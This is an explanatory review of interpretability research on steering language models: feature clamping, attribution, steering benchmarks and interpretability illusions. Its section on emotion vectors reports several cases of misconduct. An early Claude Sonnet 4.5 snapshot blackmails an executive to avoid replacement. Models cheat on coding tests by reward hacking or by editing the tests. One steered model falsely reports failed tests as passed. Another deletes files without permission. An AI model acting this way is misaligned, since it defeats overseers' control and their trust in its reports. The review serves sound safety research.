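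In its summary, Anthropic presumes that this feature helps Claude recognise scams and warn people about them. If so, turning it up should have made the model more suspicious of the request and more likely to refuse, but the model answered an ordinary request with a scam. This result could still fit that explanation if the feature's effect depends on where it's active. On the user's words, it might indicate that the user is describing a scam, while on the model's own words it might indicate that the text so far is a scam and should continue as one. Clamping the feature everywhere would produce both effects at once. Researchers could separate them by clamping it only on the user's message, or by asking the clamped model whether an innocent email is a scam.

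Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from such features, because a model can know about lies, or even be able to lie, without lying in practice. A model trained on many stories about betrayal would be expected to have features for it. The secrecy feature's response to those stories is evidence of knowledge, and what the model writes in its scratchpad when the feature is clamped is at most evidence of capability. To get evidence of actual lying, researchers would have to find the feature active while the unedited model lies, and then show that switching it off changes the answer.

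### Code errors and addition

Some less famous examples in the same paper are better evidence that later layers use a feature. One feature is active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to other programming mistakes, such as dividing by zero. When the researchers clamped it to 3 on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to −5 on code with the misspelling, the model gave the output 3, which the code would have printed without the mistake.

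The model had to add 1 and 2 to get that answer, so it isn't a stock phrase. But the edit may only have made error messages less likely, leaving the sum as the most natural continuation.

Another feature is active on the name of a function that adds its inputs, but not on the name of one that multiplies them. If a function "bar" calls "foo", and "foo" adds, the feature is also active on "bar". The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies, with the inputs 1 and 2, and clamped the addition feature to 5. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and said that the function returns the sum.

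This resembles the function vectors described earlier, which trigger a procedure rather than a particular word, and Templeton and colleagues make the same comparison. Testing a few more inputs would make the case much stronger. Given 4 and 5, a model that had switched from multiplying to adding should answer 9, while a model that was only being pushed towards "3" should still answer 3.

### Switching off features in the Kobe Bryant question

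Amplifying a feature introduces something that the model didn't compute. Templeton and colleagues also set naturally active features to zero, one at a time and at a single token, and measured the change in the next-token prediction. Their main example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To complete it, the model has to get from the player to his team or city, then to California, and then to Sacramento. The researchers compared "Sacramento" with "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals.

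Testing each feature takes a separate run of the model, so they also used a faster estimate called attribution:

attribution of feature k = fₖ(h) × (g · dₖ)

As before, fₖ(h) is the feature's activation and dₖ is its direction. The gradient g measures how the gap between the scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany" changes with small changes in the activation h. A very active feature can therefore contribute little to the gap if its slope, g · dₖ, is small. With invented numbers, a feature with an activation of 10 and a slope of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one with an activation of 1 and a slope of 0.8 contributes 0.8.

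The five features whose removal had the largest effect were labelled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. A search for highly active features could easily have missed most of them, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Across this example and a simpler one about emotions, the effect of removal had a correlation of 0.12 with activation and about 0.81 with attribution.

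The researchers then asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, expecting the answer Boston. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, which makes sense because naming the rival doesn't require knowing the state. If the California feature only supported a general association with Bryant, removing it would probably have mattered for both questions.

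This experiment gives more direct evidence about whether the model uses these features than the Golden Gate demonstration does. The model had computed the activations itself in response to the question, and removing one reduced the support for the right answer. Zero is also an ordinary value for a feature, since most features are inactive on any given token. The effect depended on whether the question required the information that the feature represented, much as it would in a changed-task test.

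Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used other wrong answers for comparison, the method sometimes picked out vaguer features about trivia or geography, and for some prompts it found no interesting intermediate steps. Removing the California feature also doesn't test whether later layers use it to represent California. Researchers could test this by replacing it with the feature for another state, at its normal strength, and checking whether the model names that state's capital.

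Attribution also gives the paper's best evidence about refusal. When a user asks how to make methamphetamine and the reply has begun with "I", the feature that contributes most to the next word, "cannot", is a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. This is an estimate for a single prompt, but it concerns the model's ordinary processing. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm separately from refusal and that this representation can affect whether they refuse. By contrast, amplifying the scam email feature tenfold reduced refusal.

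### Labels from the strongest activations

A label based on a feature's strongest examples may not describe what the feature usually responds to. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, text at the Golden Gate feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates by eye, from a published graph, that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations.

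Templeton and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They reply that the largest activations influence the model most, and that weaker ones often involve something related, such as other San Francisco landmarks. A reader of the post likewise suggested weighting activations by their strength. Suppose that 90% of a feature's activations average 5% of its maximum and don't fit the label, while the other 10% average 60% and do. The strong activations then make up 57% of the total (0.06 of 0.105). The label would describe most of what the feature contributes, but only 10% of the times it's active.

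How much this matters depends on how researchers use the feature. Clamping it to 10 uses only the strong end, where the label is most accurate, so the Golden Gate demonstration doesn't address the criticism. The post gives the example of a monitor that shuts a model down whenever the "code error" feature is active. This monitor would raise many false alarms, and with a higher threshold it would miss some real errors. Removing a feature is also risky, because its unexplained weak activations may serve other functions.

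The post's second complaint is that the features depend on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues list 22 safety-related features from their smallest dictionary, and by the post's count only seven have a counterpart among those listed from the largest. A reader fairly objected that the lists were never meant to be complete. But the paper reports that a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and 11 in the largest. Counting features therefore can't show whether a model has one concept of San Francisco or 11, or how many concepts of deception it has.

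### How well do features steer?

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the original clamping experiments as qualitative. Templeton and colleagues did compare clamping with difference-in-means vectors on seven concepts, building each vector from only one or two examples of the concept and its opposite. The vectors worked about as well as clamping for gender bias and agreement but failed for the other five concepts, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. The researchers cautioned that more examples might change the result.

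Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, ran a much larger comparison on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the trained methods got 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that did not. A language model then rated the steered replies from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept (a), followed the user's instruction (b) and read as fluent text (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

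score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a reply that talks about a bridge but ignores the question scores zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
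| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects the concept best | 0.157 | 0.917 |

In the last two rows, choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. So a feature that responds reliably to a concept may do little to produce it. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the poor steering to shallow automatic labels, which often describe individual words. Their main comparison also added the feature's direction to the activations, whereas Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature.

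Later work has revised the ranking. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) finds that most features are either input features, which respond to a concept, or output features, which promote it, and that only a few are both. After the researchers removed features with weak effects on the output, the rest steered better than any other activation-based method at one layer and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at another. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and name features and got close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement, although LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

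The best way to select features is still unsettled. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge features using both the texts that activate them and the effects of steering them. On Gemma 2 2B, its selection scored 30.5% higher than the earlier output filter and 23.2% higher than no filter, so the earlier filter must have done about 6% worse than no filter in this test.

These results make autoencoder features look better as tools, but they don't justify assuming that a label based on a feature's inputs also describes its effects. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, because it only trains features to help reconstruct activations. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that such features need not be useful for steering. The features for the bridge and for flattery seem to be among the few that are useful for both reconstruction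 and steering. Templeton and colleagues chose them as examples, so they can't show how common such features are.

### Strengths that real inputs never produce

When a feature is clamped to ten times its maximum, the later layers process an activation unlike any they received in training. Part of the effect may come from the feature crowding out the rest of the activation. Many transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature's highest natural value is 2, and that the rest of the activation has length 10 and lies at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the feature's component is 0.20 and the rest is 0.98. If researchers clamp the feature to 20, its component rises to 0.89 and the rest falls to 0.45. The model then receives a stronger signal about the bridge and less than half the usual signal about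 everything else, including the user's question. This could explain why the model keeps bringing up the bridge, even if the feature normally has only a slight influence.

Negative clamps raise a different problem because a feature's activation can't fall below zero. Clamping the assistant feature to −2 adds a vector that the autoencoder never uses to describe a real activation, so the clamp means neither "no assistant" nor "the opposite of an assistant". The model's reply under this edit, "I am a person who is here to help you", is therefore weak evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

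Templeton and colleagues suspect that clamping needs such large values because it changes one feature without changing the others that are usually active with it. Researchers could test this by raising the whole group to levels seen in real text, which should make the model mention the bridge if the suspicion is right. They could also clamp the bridge feature alone, lower its value step by step to its natural maximum, and measure the probabilities of bridge-related words. These may shift at much lower values than are needed to change the topic of the reply. A small effect in the same direction at the natural maximum would suggest that the extreme output exaggerates something the feature normally does. No effect, or a different one, would mean that the behaviour occurs only when the feature is amplified beyond its normal range.

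Without such measurements, the amplified output is evidence of what the later layers can do with a direction. This is informative for the bridge feature, because a random direction would be very unlikely to produce bridge-themed replies. It's less informative for sycophancy. Anthropic says in its summary that the praise feature doesn't mean Claude will be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be". Clamping the feature to 5 shows that the model can write lavish flattery, but asking the model for flattery would show that too.

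## Emotion vectors and misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Amplifying a feature reveals more about a model's ordinary behaviour if the feature is also active when the unsteered model behaves that way. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, along directions labelled with emotions and measured how often it resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks. They also tracked activity along the same directions while the model did these things without steering.

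The researchers found what they call "functional emotions", which are patterns of behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

### Vectors from stories

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 stories in all. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. Since every emotion had the same topics, the subtraction should remove most of what the topics contribute. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations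 varied in emotionally neutral conversations.

To check whether the vectors responded only to emotional vocabulary, the researchers used prompts in which only a number changed, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". They measured the activation at the last token before the reply. As the dose became dangerous, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and that of the "calm" vector fell, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* gives the doses as 500 to 16,000 mg.

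In another version, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in late layers. The user still sounded happy, so the vector was responding to the danger in the situation rather than to the user's expressed mood.

The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming text, whoever has it, rather than a lasting mood of the assistant. In eight prompts where a suitable reply would differ in emotion from the user's message, readings at the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings just before the reply. The readings just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional content, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the message.

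### Preferences between activities

For the first steering experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the activities in each pair, presented in both orders, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

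The researchers then steered half of the activities by adding an emotion vector to the activations at the tokens describing them. The added vector was half as long as the average activation at that layer. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an unsteered one half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

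Each activity appeared under both letters, so this result can't be explained by a push towards A or B, like the one Gao and colleagues found in other steering vectors. The same vector favoured whichever option it was applied to. But the result doesn't show that the model used a concept as specific as bliss. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted preferences beforehand. A general signal for pleasant and unpleasant things could produce much of that pattern.

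### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Anthropic ran this test on an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

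Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports a 72% rate under desperation steering. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give the same figure but attribute it to adding "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, and report that the opposite edit reduced blackmail to 0%. Anthropic's summary describes the two vectors' effects separately, which fits the first account better. If the second account is right, 72% is too high a figure for adding "desperate" alone.

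The other test used coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. All the test lists shared a mathematical property, so a shortcut could pass the tests without working in general. Researchers call using such a shortcut reward hacking. Adding the "desperate" vector made reward hacking more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that the "desperate" vector raised the rate from 5% to 70%.

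The opposite effects of "calm" and "desperate" are evidence that the direction of the edit matters, since we would not expect a general disturbance to produce opposite effects. Other emotions changed what the model did as well as how often it did it. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. An angry person might plausibly do this, but a stronger push towards blackmail would not easily explain it.

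The activity of the "desperate" vector also changed over the course of a task without steering. In the blackmail scenario, the vector first became active when the model read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again when the model wrote in its reasoning that it had seven minutes left and chose blackmail, and returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. In the coding example, the vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

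This evidence is stronger than the Golden Gate demonstration because the model's activations also moved along the direction without steering, at the point where the steering results would predict cheating. Even so, repeated failure could raise the "desperate" reading and separately make cheating more likely, without either affecting the other. Steering might also work only at strengths that failure never produces. Ruling out the first possibility requires suppressing the direction during such runs, and ruling out the second requires comparing the size of the edit with the natural rise.

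### Tests on open models

Most replications concern the vectors rather than the misconduct. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt all 171 vectors in Gemma 2 27B, a model without chat training. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, did the same in two smaller chat models. In all three models, the main axis among the vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and matched human ratings about as well as in Claude. Neither study steered a model. Hollowell also found much of the structure in Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, so this structure may reflect little more than how people use emotion words.

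The best test of the link to misconduct is in *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). Its main vector, "task badness", comes from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, that are going badly or well. The stories never mention cheating, and the prompt for them prohibited emotional content. The vector responded to the number of failures in the sentence "Your fix has now failed the test suite for the N time", but not to the number of seconds the test had taken, so it doesn't simply track large numbers.

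They gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, coding tasks with contradictory tests and told it not to modify them. Editing or deleting a test counted as cheating. On one task, the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs. The researchers then subtracted various directions, each at a quarter of the activation's length:

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | About the same |
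| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Suppressing desperation therefore reduces cheating much more than a random edit of the same size does. But steering with nostalgia, which has no obvious connection to failing tests, also reduced cheating by 14 points, compared with 33 for desperation. On a second task, the model normally cheated 41% of the time. Adding desperation raised the rate to 83%, and adding task badness raised it to 87%.

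Subtracting either desperation or task badness at this strength changed scores on four standard benchmarks by less than two points, so damage to the model's general abilities doesn't explain the reduction in cheating. With task badness subtracted, the model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. In the runs where it still cheated, it did so at a median of turn 62 instead of turn 45.

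Doubling the strength eliminated cheating, but for a worse reason: in 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed when the test output showed a failure. The reported fall in blackmail to 0% could have a similar cause, since a model that no longer registered the threat of replacement would not blackmail anyone. Researchers therefore need to check that the steered model still understands its situation.

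Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues got weaker results from two other models. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting desperation had no effect at a low strength but reduced cheating from 42% to 28% at twice that strength, while random directions made no significant difference. On another task, where the instructions didn't say clearly whether copying a competitor's work was allowed, neither desperation nor task badness changed the cheating rate. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random directions cut it to 0.7%. That random edit made the model reason much longer and solve more problems honestly. An experiment with only one random direction could have missed this effect.

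The edits were also much larger than any change the model produced by itself. Over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, its task badness reading rose about 2.3 points, from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. The smallest edit was 12.5%, which lowered cheating from 97% to 83% on one task and raised it from 41% to 75% on the other. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the edit, a change of natural size would move these rates by only about 3 and 6 points. The true influence could be larger, because the researchers edited only one layer. But in 73% of the runs without cheating, the reading at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so the state can be at most one of several causes.

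### Desperation, a desperate character or a failing task

The model may be using a concept of desperation, continuing a text about a desperate character, or responding to something broader, such as urgency. The first two explanations overlap. Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as a character that the language model writes, using what it learned about people from human text. Working out what a desperate character would do next requires some representation of desperation, and the vector was active for both the executive's emails and the model's own reasoning.

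The character reading does exclude the further claim that the desperation belongs to the model rather than to someone it is writing about. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that steering can't establish this claim, because a feature can influence the output by helping to predict text. Goldenberg and Gross likewise accept that Claude represents emotion concepts but deny that these function as emotions, which in people narrow attention, speed up decisions and change motivation. The change in Qwen's persistence is a small step towards the kind of evidence they ask for, but it is not evidence about whether the model feels anything.

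Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, in some cases without any emotional language and with reasoning that looked calm and methodical. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." These results fit poorly with a simpler version of the character reading, in which the vector just makes the model write like a desperate person.

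*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) also treats the model's calm tone while cheating as evidence against desperation. On this view, the model represents situations, such as having few options left, and the emotion vectors capture these because people describe them in emotional terms. Steering along "desperate" would then be a proxy for steering along the situation. But people can be desperate without sounding it, and a chat model's training may discourage outbursts, so the tone of the replies doesn't decide between the two explanations.

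The Qwen results give more support to a broader state than to desperation alone. The task badness vector reduced cheating more than the desperation vector did, even though its stories were written to contain no emotion. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the task badness vector in two, the part that overlapped with emotion vectors reduced cheating to 33%, while the remainder reduced it only to 70%. The overlapping part mixed desperation with other emotions, including feeling overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. This suggests that "desperation" is too narrow a label, but not that emotion concepts are irrelevant.

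The broader state can't simply be negative emotion, because some negative emotions reduce misconduct. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic reports steering experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vector made an earlier version of the model deliberate less and take more of these actions, while adding frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Similarly, reducing the "nervous" vector in Sonnet 4.5 increased blackmail. An unpleasant emotion may make a model look for a way out in one situation and deliberate more in another.

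The broader state also does not appear to be a general estimate of success. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that reflects whether the model is on the right track and affects its confidence. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt this direction in their larger Qwen model, its cosine with the task badness vector was 0.00. The two vectors are therefore not the same, though they could still be related because the methods differ.

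Urgency remains a serious candidate for what the "desperate" vector represents. "Urgent" is among the words the vector promotes most, and both the approaching shutdown and the impossible time limit involve time pressure. Researchers could ask the steered model about a cook who is in a hurry but not desperate, with two minutes left and a dish that is nearly ready. If steering raises the model's estimate of the cook's hurry without changing its estimate of the cook's desperation, "urgency" is the better label.

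The blackmail and coding tests can't distinguish desperation from a push towards misconduct, because in both of them the desperate choice is also the dishonest one. A test with a changed task could. Suppose the assistant can avoid replacement only by admitting a mistake it has concealed. Desperation should then make it more likely to confess, while a push towards misconduct should make it more likely to keep the mistake hidden.

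## Other explanations that fit successful steering

The same vector could be labeled desperation, urgency or a failing task. Other explanations for successful steering apply whatever the label. Many different vectors might work equally well, the edit might work through a pathway in the network that ordinary inputs never use, or it might only make one kind of answer more or less likely. Steering can also fail on a concept that the model does use if the edit moves activations along the wrong path.

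### Many vectors with the same effect

Calling a vector "honesty" suggests that this vector, rather than some other, is responsible for the change in output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's output can't single out one vector. For a small edit, the output scores o change approximately in proportion to the edit:

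o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J, the Jacobian, is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one output score changes with one number in the activation. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and adding n to the steering vector makes no difference to the output. The vectors with this property make up the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

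Suppose an activation has three numbers and the model has two output scores. The first score rises with the first and third numbers, and the second score rises with the second and third. The vector n = (1, 1, −1) then changes neither score. Subtracting two or three copies of n from v = (2, 0, 0) gives very different vectors with the same effect:

| Vector | Change in first score | Change in second score | Cosine with v |
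|---|---|---|---|
| v = (2, 0, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 |
| v − 2n = (0, −2, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 |
| v − 3n = (−1, −3, 3) | −1 + 3 = 2 | −3 + 3 = 0 | −0.23 |

The algebra is correct, but a real model may not have such a null space. The model has far more output scores than activation numbers, roughly 50,000 compared with a few thousand, so every direction could affect some score. The slopes also differ from prompt to prompt, and n would have to lie in the null space for every prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, reports that a search of one residual-stream layer in GPT-2 Small found no directions that affect no later component. More plausibly, many directions have only small effects.

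Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and conclude that most dimensions are inert. But 200 activations can vary around their average in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B would look inert whatever the model did with them. Venkatesh and Kurapath also acknowledge that they have not verified that later layers ignore changes in the dimensions where activations vary little.

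### Were the additions large enough to matter?

Their main experiment covers five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed a difference in means v from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random vector at right angles to it. They then used classifiers to compare the outputs from steering with v and with the sum. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

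However, the random vectors had length 1, while v kept its original length, which the paper does not report. If v had a length of 20, adding one of the random vectors would turn it by less than three degrees. Two nearly identical vectors should produce similar outputs whether or not there is a null space.

In a second experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compare two vectors that differ much more, the difference in means and the main axis along which the activations vary. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors have a cosine of −0.54, so they point in largely opposite directions, yet the effect size d between their steered outputs is only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider this their most striking case of equivalence. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the sentiment of the text much. All their effect sizes compare steered outputs with each other, not with unsteered output. An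 axis also has no preferred direction, so they could equally well have reversed the second vector. If the reversed vector also counted as equivalent, the test would not be detecting steering.

Another test included prompts on new topics and in new genres. In that test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but noisier scores should make d smaller, because d is divided by the spread of the scores.

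Results in an appendix, where the added vector is as long as v, clearly show that the added vectors do not lie in a null space. In Qwen, adding one moved the next-token scores 85–105% as far as v had moved them from their unsteered values. In Llama, the range was 54–84%.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the orthogonal vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector did. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second. But the replacement is a larger edit, because the difference between two unrelated vectors of equal length is √2 times as long as either, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, if all directions mattered equally. The ratios in Llama were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because v moved the scores further than an orthogonal vector of the same length did. That suggests v is special rather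 than one of many interchangeable vectors.

Even where many vectors do work, they may share one mechanism. The three vectors in the small example change the output scores in the same way, so they are in effect the same edit. Refusal vectors with low cosine similarity to one another also act through largely the same circuits. The fact that many vectors work is a good reason not to call any one of them the model's concept, but they may still act on a state that the model uses.

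Two directions that have the same effect on one behaviour may still differ in their effects on others. The harmfulness and refusal directions both caused refusals, but they had different effects when the model had to answer a question about harm.

### Routes the model does not normally use

An edit can also produce the expected output by an unexpected route. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y:

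h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first hidden number varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so that h is (1, 0, 1). Researchers replace its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from a run with input 5, where h is (5, 0, 5). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to represent the input, although it doesn't include h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two runs determines the size of the edit, and the edit changes the output through h₂, which is normally zero.

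Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found one in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and it has to continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues still found a direction inside that MLP that shifted the answer when patched. They found it with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired change in output.

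For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream just after the same layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% removes the preference and higher values reverse it:

| Patch | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

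The "ignored part" is the part that the MLP's output weights cancel or, in the residual stream, the part that the main attention heads for this task don't read. If the direction carries the signal by itself, removing the ignored part should make little difference. This was the case in the residual stream but not in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the MLP learned anything about names.

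Most steering edits act on the residual stream, where this illusion is less likely. But steering by addition can activate a silent component more directly, without a second, varying component such as h₁, because the researcher chooses the size of the edit. In the tiny network, adding 2 to h₂ also changes the output from 1 to 5.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for illusions also rejects the right answer. In the tiny network, the right answer is (0, 0, 1), the direction of h₃. Part of this direction has no effect on the output, because raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is only 20% of the original effect.

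That figure depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say that rescaling would make the right direction look worse. But their objection still holds, because rescaling also restores the full effect of the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the right direction does. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network because it has only one output number, so every direction leaves the same remainder apart from its length. The MLP in GPT-2 Small has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

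Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the model's final answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They regard this as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues consider a partial shift meaningful, since several components often contribute to the same signal. The two groups also disagree about whether to call such directions "illusions". Wu and colleagues see them as a normal feature of distributed representations, because natural activations often vary in ways that later layers ignore.

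Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that difference-in-means edits, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and trained patches all move activations away from those that real inputs produce. This shift is harmless for many claims about a model if it doesn't affect later computation. It is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway and the claim is about how the model normally works.

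Both kinds occur in the tiny network, where every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but the mismatch is harmless because the output ignores h₁. Patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1), and the output now depends on a nonzero h₂, which no input produces.

### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which successful edits work through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases where this was known by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway became active only above the highest level that any test prompt reached, so the pathways didn't change the models' answers to those prompts. After a successful edit, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the edit had depended on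 them.

The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". The edits included difference-in-means vectors at up to five times their natural size and directions trained by distributed alignment search. The trained directions were especially likely to work through the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, they accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of the successful edits that used directions trained with the pathways present.

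The distance between an edited activation and its nearest natural neighbour did not identify these cases. On the pronoun task, this distance had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so the edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than the other successful edits. An edited activation can therefore be close to natural ones and still cause unnatural activity later in the model.

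Liu and Chen got better results by looking at the later layers. They restricted each neuron in those layers to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified cases where steering succeeded by the wrong route with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When a pathway relied on unusual combinations of ordinary values, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

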